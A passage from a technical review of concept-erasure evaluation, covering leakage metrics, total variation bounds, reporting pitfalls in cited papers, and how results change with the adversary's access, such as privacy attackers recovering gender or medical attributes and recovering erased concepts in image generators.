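| Worst-group score | The highest score within any group, such as a profession | Above the usual chance value | What the group itself reveals about the concept |

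The earlier narrow and wide classes show how AUC can fail. If the probe's score is x, the AUC is exactly 0.5 because both classes are symmetric around zero, yet a rule that uses x² has 66% accuracy.

Balanced accuracy is noisier for rare concepts. With 2,400 test items, its standard error at chance is about 1 percentage point when the classes are balanced, but 1.7 points when only 10% of the items belong to the rarer class. The error is larger because those 240 items determine half the score.

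A worst-group score can reveal leakage that barely changes the average. If a probe predicts gender with 80% accuracy in one of 28 equally large professions and 50% in the others, its average is only 51.1%. But the worst-group score is the highest of many scores, so luck alone can push it above 50%. With 100 balanced test biographies per profession, a probe that guessed at random would have a highest score of about 60% on average. The tester should therefore estimate the highest score expected by chance by shuffling gender within each profession.

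Measuring leakage in bits also distinguishes between leaks that give the same accuracy. For example, when the classes are balanced, a vector that hints weakly at everyone's gender can give the same accuracy as one that completely reveals the gender of a few people, but it leaks fewer bits.

| What the vector reveals | Best accuracy | AUC | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's gender, with 55% certainty | 55% | 0.55 | 0.007 |
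| The gender of one person in ten, with full certainty | 55% | 0.595 | 0.100 |

These are the two extremes for a balanced concept with a best accuracy of 55%, and they differ by a factor of 14. The second leak is worse for the people concerned.

### The best possible probe and total variation distance

Balanced accuracy has an exact link to the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) defines TV as the largest difference between two groups in how often a test outputs 1, taken over all tests that output 0 or 1.

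A gender probe is such a test. Let s be how often it answers "male" for men and t how often it does so for women. It is right for a share s of the men and 1 − t of the women, so its balanced accuracy is

(s + 1 − t)/2 = (1 + (s − t))/2.

The best possible probe makes s − t as large as possible, and that maximum is TV. The best balanced accuracy is therefore

A = (1 + TV)/2.

In the example with 90% prevalence, TV is 0.544 − 0.100 = 0.444, which gives 72.2% again.

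TV also limits how much the acceptance rates of any classifier that uses the vectors can differ between two groups. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves that the optimal adversary's score is an upper bound on this difference. The proof requires the optimal adversary, so the bound may not hold for a trained probe's score, which is only a lower bound on TV.

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, treat a lower bound on TV as an upper bound. Their method erases a concept from an image generator by training it against a discriminator, which tries to tell from an image whether the prompt mentioned the concept. They argue that if this discriminator cannot exceed 55% accuracy, TV is at most 0.1, and so no event can differ in probability by more than 0.1 between the two kinds of prompt. This is true only if no other discriminator could do better, since (1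 + 0.1)/2 is 55%. A particular discriminator that reaches 55% shows only that TV is at least 0.1, before allowing for sampling error. Another might reach 90%, which would put TV at 0.8 or more.

Fu and colleagues' theorem assumes an ideal discriminator, which they acknowledge they don't have in practice. They suggest that a fairly small network is enough, and they train it together with the generator, an arrangement that misled testers in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. Their better evidence comes from separate recognisers. After erasure, a face recognition system identified the erased celebrity in 0.4% of images, down from 98.7% before. That measures one event directly, but it doesn't limit the others.

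As with mutual information, a real upper bound on TV requires restricting the encoder or the adversary. Jovanović and colleagues describe a 2022 method whose encoder is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that lets researchers compute the representation's probability densities from the input's. Researchers can then bound TV, but the bound depends on knowing the input densities. A 2019 method instead limits the adversary to functions that change only gradually as the vector changes. Jovanović and colleagues object that the best adversary may not be such a function.

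Samples alone are not enough to certify how much concept information remains. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) distinguishes a true certificate, which covers every classifier on the whole distribution, from an empirical one based on n examples, and studies how to choose an encoder that makes the two close. For ordinary language-model vectors, the two certificates can differ greatly. If no two people have the same vector, the total variation distance (TV) between the sample of men and the sample of women is 1, even when gender is unrelated to the vectors.

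### Scores below the baseline

The gap between a probe's accuracy and the majority baseline can be negative. Avitan and colleagues choose the round with the smallest absolute gap because they judge erasure by distance from chance. Choosing the lowest signed gap would favor an eraser that makes the probe consistently wrong. On a balanced concept, a probe that is wrong 60% of the time on new people is as useful to an adversary as one that is right 60% of the time, because the adversary can reverse its answers. In its proof, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* also uses an adversary that guesses the opposite of a classifier.

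Reversing a binary probe's answers mirrors its accuracy around 50%, not around the majority baseline, so an accuracy 3 points below that baseline is not equivalent to one 3 points above it. If 90% of people have the concept, a probe with 80% accuracy has a gap of −10 points, but its reversed answers are right only 20% of the time. In Avitan and colleagues' gender data, where the baseline is 53.9%, the reversed probe beats the baseline only if the original probe's accuracy is below 46.1%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because its baseline is 50% for a binary concept, so reversing a probe that scores 47% gives 53%.

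The adversary also needs some labelled examples to discover that the probe is wrong, and the errors have to persist in new data. Below-chance scores don't persist if they arose because the eraser and the probe shared data. When a concept has many values, knowing that the probe's answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one. If a probe never names the right profession out of 28 equally common ones, each answer rules out just one profession, which gives about 0.05 bits of information.

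Signs also matter when researchers average gaps. Gaps of +5 and −5 points cancel to a signed average of zero, while their absolute average is 5. Absolute gaps don't cancel, but random error inflates their average. On 2,400 balanced test items, a probe that guesses at random has an average absolute gap of about 0.8 points.

The full version of MANCE averages 0.1 at a damage limit of three points, which is lower than random guessing would give. One possible reason is a probe that gives everyone the majority answer. Avitan and colleagues' results for gender in Gemma-3-12B contain a likely case. The probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the baseline, but a new probe scored 60.6% after they also removed two directions of covariance difference. The second edit works on LEACE's output and cannot add information about gender, so the first probe must have missed about seven points, which made LEACE's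 erasure look complete. Reporting how often the probe gives each answer would make this failure easy to spot.

### Averages that leave out the hard cases

Avitan and colleagues report the lowest leakage within a damage budget, their limit on how far accuracy on the control task may fall. If an eraser exceeds the budget in every round on a setting, they leave that setting out of the eraser's average. They call the number of remaining settings the coverage.

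The table shows their results for erasing 40 attributes, such as whether someone wears lipstick, from image vectors. For each erased attribute, the control tasks were the five attributes most correlated with it. Each cell gives the average leakage in points, followed by the coverage.

| Damage budget | LEACE | Full MANCE | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.9 (20 of 40) | 0.5 (19 of 40) | 0.0 (2 of 40) |
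| 3 points | 6.2 (37 of 40) | 2.6 (34 of 40) | 0.0 (15 of 40) |
| 5 points | 6.4 (40 of 40) | 2.5 (38 of 40) | 0.0 (30 of 40) |
| 10 points | 6.4 (40 of 40) | 1.7 (40 of 40) | 0.0 (34 of 40) |

LEACE makes the same single edit at every budget. Its average still rises from 3.9 to 6.4 because the looser budget adds 20 attributes to the average, and those attributes average 8.9 points. Full MANCE also appears to get worse between the first two rows, although a looser budget can never increase the smallest absolute gap on any one attribute.

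Avitan and colleagues report an average leakage of 0.0 for Obliviator, but they average over only the 13 of 39 text settings where Obliviator stayed within the three tighter budgets, or 19 with the loosest budget. They warn that a low average over few settings is weaker evidence than the same average over all of them.

Another of their tables contradicts these coverage figures. It reports a result within budget for Obliviator on all 39 settings, with an average leakage of 4.3 points at the tightest budget and 2.7 at the loosest. In this second table, Obliviator brought 13 settings to chance at each of the three tighter budgets, which matches its coverage in the first table. The first table may therefore have left out settings where Obliviator failed to erase the concept, as well as those where it did too much damage. Either way, 0.0 is not its average leakage over all 39 settings.

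To compare erasers with different coverage, the tester can average only over the settings that every eraser kept within budget, or fill each gap with the score of the unedited vectors, which are always within budget. With the second method, if the unedited vectors leak 40 points in each of 26 missing settings, an eraser's average of 0.0 over the other 13 becomes 26.7 over all 39.

Results can also vary widely between settings when an average covers all of them. LEACE's average of 18.6 points over the text settings combines 13.3 for sycophancy, 20.4 for gender and 22.2 for safety. Within sycophancy, leakage after LEACE alone ranges from zero for four of the models to 37 points for Mistral-7B, although Avitan and colleagues write that linear methods already solve this setting. Nearly all of the models reach the baseline only after the covariance correction is added.

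### Points on a curve

Akbari et al. and Simai et al. plot the accuracies of a concept probe and a task probe against each other instead of setting a budget, with one point for each strength or stage of erasure. Akbari et al. put the origin at the majority baseline, so a point's horizontal distance from the origin is its leakage. A fair comparison of methods holds one of the two accuracies fixed. At about 56% gender accuracy on BERT vectors, Simai et al.'s method keeps about 74% profession accuracy, while Obliviator keeps 56% without the profession labels and 61% with them. The baseline for profession accuracy is about 30%, from always answering "professor".

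Simai and colleagues describe 56% as approximately random chance, but it is 2.3 points above the 53.7% baseline, which would be more than four standard errors on 10,000 test biographies. Training their eraser for 500 epochs instead of 200 brought gender accuracy closer to the baseline, from 60.4% to 54.7%, but also lowered profession accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%. Reporting the leakage from the longer run with the task accuracy from the shorter one would combine the results of two different erasers.

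### The best run and the worst run

Training the same eraser with different random seeds gives different results. Simai and colleagues train it with five seeds and report the one with the best trade-off, which they measure by summing task accuracy minus concept accuracy over the points of the curve. Reporting the best seed makes the test easier for the eraser, though they also make it harder by using the highest of three probe scores.

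Akbari and colleagues instead reported the lowest curve from three runs of Obliviator, according to their appendix, although their main text mentions five runs. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five is on average 1.2 points above the mean and the worst of three is 0.8 points below it. The same eraser would therefore look two points better under Simai and colleagues' best-of-five rule. Simai and colleagues applied their rule to every method, which makes their own comparisons more even, but picking the best seed still favours methods whose results vary more.

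A tester can reasonably choose the best of several erasers if the user will do the same, provided the tester makes the choice on the tuning sample. For someone who will train the eraser only once, the average and worst scores across seeds are more informative.

### A minimum report

Readers can judge a leakage score only if they know how it was produced. The table lists the essential details for an invented test on the biographies.

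| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 53.7% |
| Score on the untouched vectors | 99.1% |
| Score on the erased vectors | 56.0%, with a 95% interval from 54.0% to 58.0% |
| Probe panel | Logistic regression, quadratic probe, three sizes of MLP, RBF-kernel SVM and nearest neighbours; the SVM was strongest on the tuning sample |
| Sample sizes | 100,000 biographies for the eraser, 7,200 for training the probes, 2,400 for tuning and 2,400 for testing |
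| Score in bits | At least 0.012 of 0.996 bits, estimated from the test loss |

Readers need the untouched score to interpret the erased score, because a drop to 57% is large from 99% but negligible from 59%. For a rare concept, the report should also include balanced accuracy or AUC, since the first three rows could show no leakage in a case like the one with 90% prevalence. The score in bits should come from the probe with the lowest loss on the tuning sample, which may not be the most accurate probe. Compression can't replace the score in bits, because compression also depends on how many labels the tester used.

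## Matching the test to the adversary

A leakage score measures what one kind of adversary can recover. Another kind may recover more from the same vectors, so whether a concept counts as erased depends on which adversary it must be hidden from. He et al. applied LEACE to image vectors of celebrity photographs, erasing one attribute at a time, and averaged the results over 85 attribute-task pairs. A linear probe trained and scored on the eraser's own data had an AUC of exactly 0.5 every time. On new photographs, linear attackers reached 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, and MLP attackers reached 0.86 to 0.90.

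### What the adversary has

The choice of test depends first on what the adversary can see. An adversary who has the edited vectors can train any probe on them. If the adversary sees only the decisions of a classifier that uses those vectors, they can never learn more about the concept than the vectors reveal, and they usually learn much less.

The number of labelled examples the attacker has matters almost as much. In the earlier calculation for LEACE fitted on 7,200 BERT vectors, a linear attacker with unlimited labels reaches 63% accuracy, while a simple probe that learns the class means reaches about 54.5% with 1,000 labelled vectors and 51.5% with 100.

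However, an adversary who knows the eraser may have many labels. If the language model and the eraser are both public, anyone can run the 397,340 biographies through them and get an erased vector with a gender label for each. They also get each biography's original vector, so they can train a network to reconstruct original vectors from erased ones without using gender labels. The reconstruction contains no more information than the erased vector, but the concept may be easier for a probe to learn from it. A tester who assumes the adversary has only 100 labels therefore also assumes that the eraser stays secret or that nobody has similar labelled text.

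An adversary's computing power limits which probes it can train and how thoroughly. An adversary that can't retrain anything is weaker still, because it can use the concept only in the form it learned before the edit. Later retraining can remove this limit. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the final layer of their profession classifier, most of the gender bias came back.

The table applies these questions to three common uses of erasure.

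| | Fixed downstream classifier | Privacy attacker | Model's own later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A hiring tool that sorts edited vectors | Someone who downloads published vectors | The rest of BERT, after a researcher edits one layer |
| Access | Outsiders see only the tool's answers | The edited vectors | The edited vectors |
| Knowledge of the eraser | None | Assume full knowledge | None |
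| Labels and pairs | None after training | As many as public data allow | None |
| Computing power | One fixed function | Whatever the attacker can afford, now or later | The remaining layers |
| Retraining | Only when the company updates the tool | Yes | No |
| Suitable test | Compare the answers across groups and train a second classifier on them | Train fresh probes of many kinds, with and without undoing the edit | Apply probes trained before the edit and measure the change in the model's output |

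### An attacker with outside knowledge

He and colleagues consider shared chest X-ray vectors, which should help others detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether a patient has a chest tube. The attacker could be another hospital that knows from its own records which of its patients had tubes and wants to find out about the other patients. It would have labels for some of the released vectors but no access to the eraser.

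Collapsed lungs and chest tubes often occur together, so the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker using only the vectors reached 0.804. An attacker who also knew each patient's diagnosis could still tell who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771 (chance is 0.5). A hospital that compared only the first two numbers would wrongly conclude that the vectors reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

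The evidence comes from one pair of labels, and each test fold had only 34 images showing a tube without a collapsed lung. Still, the 95% interval runs from 0.744 to 0.797, far from chance. Assuming that the attacker lacks the diagnosis would be risky, since the vectors predict it well and some releases include it. He and colleagues advise hospitals that worry about nonlinear attackers to use a nonlinear eraser that works within diagnosis groups, or to restrict who can get the vectors and how recipients may use them.

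### Undoing a published edit

Simai and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the eraser. They used the final-layer states of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, at the end of equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts. They compared their conditional autoencoder with three simpler edits that move toxic states towards non-toxic ones: MiMiC; mean matching, which makes only the group averages agree; and activation addition, which adds a fixed vector.

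Each of the three simpler edits has an exact inverse that anyone who knows the edit can compute. Simai and colleagues trained new probes on the edited states, then undid each edit and trained new probes on the restored states. In a separate test, they trained a probe on unedited states and applied it, without retraining, to the edited toxic states.

| Edit | Fresh probe's accuracy on toxicity | Fresh probe's accuracy after undoing the edit | Toxic states that the frozen probe calls non-toxic |
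|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | – | 14.6% |
| Mean matching | 99.2% | 99.2% | 79.5% |
| Activation addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| MiMiC | 71.3% | 84.9% | 93.7% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 77.1% | 77.1% | 92.9% |

Before anyone undoes the edits, MiMiC seems to erase more than the autoencoder. Afterwards it is clearly worse.

Undoing MiMiC added no information about toxicity, because an attacker without labels has to apply the same inverse to every state, and an invertible map leaves mutual information unchanged. MiMiC's inverse is affine, and the first layer of an MLP can absorb any affine map, so a perfectly trained MLP would score the same whether or not MiMiC was undone. The 13.6-point difference is therefore leakage that the fresh probe missed because of how it trained. A tester always has the eraser, so including this attack takes almost no extra effort.

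The autoencoder's result is weaker evidence than it looks. The autoencoder compresses each state to a code of 512 numbers and has no exact inverse to apply, so the second score just repeats the first. An attacker could still train a network on pairs of codes and original states to approximate the originals. Even without any inversion, the score of 77.1% is far above the 50% expected by chance and above the 71.4% that topic alone gives.

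The version that Simai and colleagues tested this way also can't generate usable text. When it replaced the model's state at every step, perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. For generation, they keep the original state and add the difference between two decoded vectors, one for each concept value. This second version doesn't force the whole state through the small code, so the inversion test's result may not apply to it.

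### When frozen and fresh probes disagree

A frozen probe and a fresh probe can give opposite results on the same edit. Activation addition made the frozen probe classify 99.4% of toxic states as non-toxic, but a fresh probe recovered the original label every time. Simai and colleagues found the same pattern when they edited gender in Llama-2-7B's states for the biographies. They measured how often the model then gave more probability to words of the target gender, and how well fresh probes recovered the original gender.

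| Edit | Model prefers target-gender words | Fresh probe's accuracy on original gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1% |
| Mean matching | 81.4% | 93.8% |
| Activation addition | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| MiMiC | 90.2% | 89.1% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 99.2% | 63.3% |

The three simpler edits changed the model's predictions as intended, but they made the original gender easier to recover. An invented example in which each vector is a single number shows how this can happen. Men's vectors are normally distributed around −1 and women's around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups are equally large. A fixed classifier labels anything above zero "woman". The edit adds a constant to every man's vector and leaves the women's unchanged.

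| Added to each man's vector | Men whom the fixed classifier calls women | Fresh probe's accuracy on original gender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 50% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Adding 2 makes the groups identical. Adding 6 fools the fixed classifier almost perfectly, but it moves the men so far past the women that their vectors are easy to recognise.

This is possible only because the edit depends on the person's gender. An edit computed from the vector alone can't add information about gender, and adding the same constant to everyone wouldn't change a fresh probe's accuracy. The scores above 78.1% therefore suggest that the simpler edits treated men and women differently. Overshooting is a plausible explanation for activation addition, but it fits mean matching less well because that method aims for the other group's average.

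The 99.3% does no harm if the goal is only to make the model write about a woman instead of a man, but the same edit would fail badly as privacy protection. The autoencoder did better on both measures, though it lowered profession accuracy by 6.7 points. Its 63.3% is still too high if the goal is to hide gender from anyone who gets the vectors.

### Leakage through a classifier's answers

Suppose a company erases gender with a linear method, trains a linear profession classifier on the result, and lets outsiders see only the predicted profession. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a second linear classifier can recover gender from that prediction, though researchers once assumed this setup was safe. Publishing the class probabilities has the same problem.

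In the earlier four-quadrant example, the first classifier's weight vectors could be (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A man at (1, 1) gets the scores 2, 0, −2 and 0. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of 77.6%, 10.5%, 1.4% and 10.5%. A woman at (1, −1) gets the same four probabilities in a different order, with the highest for the fourth class.

Classes 1 and 3 are the men's quadrants. Their probabilities add up to 79% for every man and 21% for every woman, so a second linear classifier that adds these two outputs recovers gender perfectly. Publishing the raw scores instead would not hide gender, because anyone can apply the softmax to them.

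Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this works for any set of planes that divides the space into regions, provided that all the vectors in a region share the same gender. Their construction goes in steps:

1. Give the first classifier one class per region.
2. For each region, add up the vectors perpendicular to the planes, with a plus sign if the region lies on a plane's positive side and a minus sign if it lies on the negative side. The sum is that class's weight vector.
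3. Multiply all the weights by a large number, which pushes the probability of the correct region towards 100%.
4. Let a second classifier assign each region to its gender.

With balanced genders, the answers then reveal almost a full bit of information about each person's gender. Real vectors may not divide so neatly. In the tests on the biographies, ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it.

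A binary classifier is safer, because its acceptance rates for men and women can differ only slightly if no linear classifier predicts gender much better than chance. This is true even if the genders are unevenly split within each profession, but only if men and women are equally common overall. In the earlier example with 90% prevalence, no classifier could beat the majority baseline, but a rule that accepted everyone with the leftover feature would accept 54.4% of one group and 10% of the other.

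The most direct test for this use is to collect the deployed classifier's predictions for new people and train a second classifier to predict gender from them, using both the top class and the probabilities if outsiders can see both. Some of the second classifier's accuracy will come from the correlation between profession and gender. The tester has to repeat the test whenever the company retrains its classifier.

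### A model's own later layers

In an interpretability experiment, a researcher erases a concept at one layer, runs the rest of the model, and takes any change in the output as evidence that the model used the concept. The later layers are the adversary. They are frozen, so a newly trained probe that recovers the concept does not show that those layers could recover it.

According to *LEACE*, a model can't use a concept that no classifier in a family can predict, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers are less expressive than a stack of nonlinear layers, so the paper also introduces concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to each layer in turn. This removes the concept again if it becomes linearly readable between layers, but a layer could still use it within its own computation.

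Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well such edits work on BERT. The task was to choose between "locks" and "lock" in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". The correct form depends on whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, not on the number of the nearby noun, "keys". They trained probes for the number of each noun on unedited vectors, using sentences chosen so that the two numbers were unrelated. They then froze the probes, edited the subject's number in vectors from other sentences, and applied both probes to the edited vectors.

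They tested two kinds of edit. A removal tries to delete the subject's number, while a swap tries to change singular to plural or the reverse. Completeness measures whether the edit did its job. For a swap, it is the probability that the frozen probe gives to the new number. For a removal, the ideal is a probe that gives both numbers 50%, so

completeness = 1 − 2 |p − ½|,

where p is the probability it gives to "singular". Selectivity measures how little the probe's prediction for the other noun changes, from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The table gives the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

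| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The nonlinear methods change a vector, within a fixed limit, so that an MLP predicts the other grammatical number. They did much more damage to the other noun than AlterRep did in the last layer. But they were all more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep led only in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent number less linearly in its earlier layers. The comparison covers only swaps because both removal methods are linear, so the experiment does not show how well a nonlinear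 eraser would work.

The low completeness scores of INLP and RLACE do not prove that the original number survived, because the formula gives a confident wrong answer the same low score as a confident right one. INLP's 0.33 means that the frozen probe still assigned, on average, about 83% probability to one number or the other. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP and has perfect completeness.

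Canby and colleagues think the problem lies in removal itself. Neither the frozen probes nor the later layers of BERT were trained on vectors without grammatical number, and no obvious English sentence would produce one, though a sentence about sheep might come close. A change in the output after a removal could mean that BERT used the concept or that the edit gave it an input unlike any it had learned to handle. Reporting the frozen probe's accuracy as well as its confidence would help to separate leftover information from the effects of unfamiliar input.

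The ideal result also depends on whether the adversary can retrain. In this dataset, 69.8% of the subjects are singular. After a perfect removal, a fresh probe would learn that share and predict "singular" with 69.8% probability for every example. On Canby and colleagues' scale, that would give a completeness of 0.60, even though no information is left. They therefore use the label shares as the target for an adversary that can retrain, and 50% for a frozen model.

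### Image generators

Results vary similarly by adversary in tests of image generators, where erasure changes the generator itself so that it stops producing a certain object or style. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. For four of these methods, the table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in the generated images. The last column gives the same score for concepts that the methods should have left alone.

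| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised prompt | Half-finished image | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The original generator ran the first 10 of 50 steps to produce the partly generated images, and the edited generator ran the remaining 40. STEREO withstood optimised prompts fairly well but not this kind of visual context. But the partly generated images may already contain the object's outline, which could account for some of the recovery.

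The noise test results also need careful interpretation because Lu and colleagues kept the best of several images. With an ordinary prompt, at least one of seven independent images from UCE would show the concept 27% of the time, so the extra attempts could explain UCE's entire 21.9% on the noise test. They would not explain the result for ESD-u, for which the same calculation gives only 7%.

An adversary who can retrain the generator is even stronger. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, found that erased concepts often came back after light fine-tuning. One of their methods, DreamBooth, is designed to teach a generator new subjects from a few pictures, so its success alone does not show that the old concept survived. A useful control would be to teach the same concept to a generator that had never seen it. If the generator that underwent erasure learns the concept much faster,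 it probably retained some information about it.

### How strong the adversary should be

Nearly every erasure method fails against an adversary without limits, such as one who can match each edited vector to its original biography, so testing against that adversary doesn't help anyone choose between methods. At the other extreme, a linear probe trained and scored on the data used to fit LEACE always shows perfect erasure, so that test is equally uninformative.

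It seems best for a test to limit what the adversary has access to, but not how skillfully it uses that access. The situation can impose real limits on access. For example, a job applicant sees only one decision, and a partner hospital has records only for its own patients. But once a company has published its vectors, it can usually only hope that attackers lack skill or don't learn how the eraser works. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the key. An ordinary eraser has no key, so it can protect against a determined attacker only by destroying the information.

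A tester can also show how much the result depends on the adversary's limits by repeating the strongest attack with 100, 1,000 and 100,000 labels, and with and without knowledge of the eraser. If the attack stays at chance with 100 labels but reaches 70% accuracy with 100,000, the eraser may be good enough for a hiring tool whose vectors never leave the company, but it is not good enough for vectors that anyone can download, because nobody can take those back when more labels or better probes become available.
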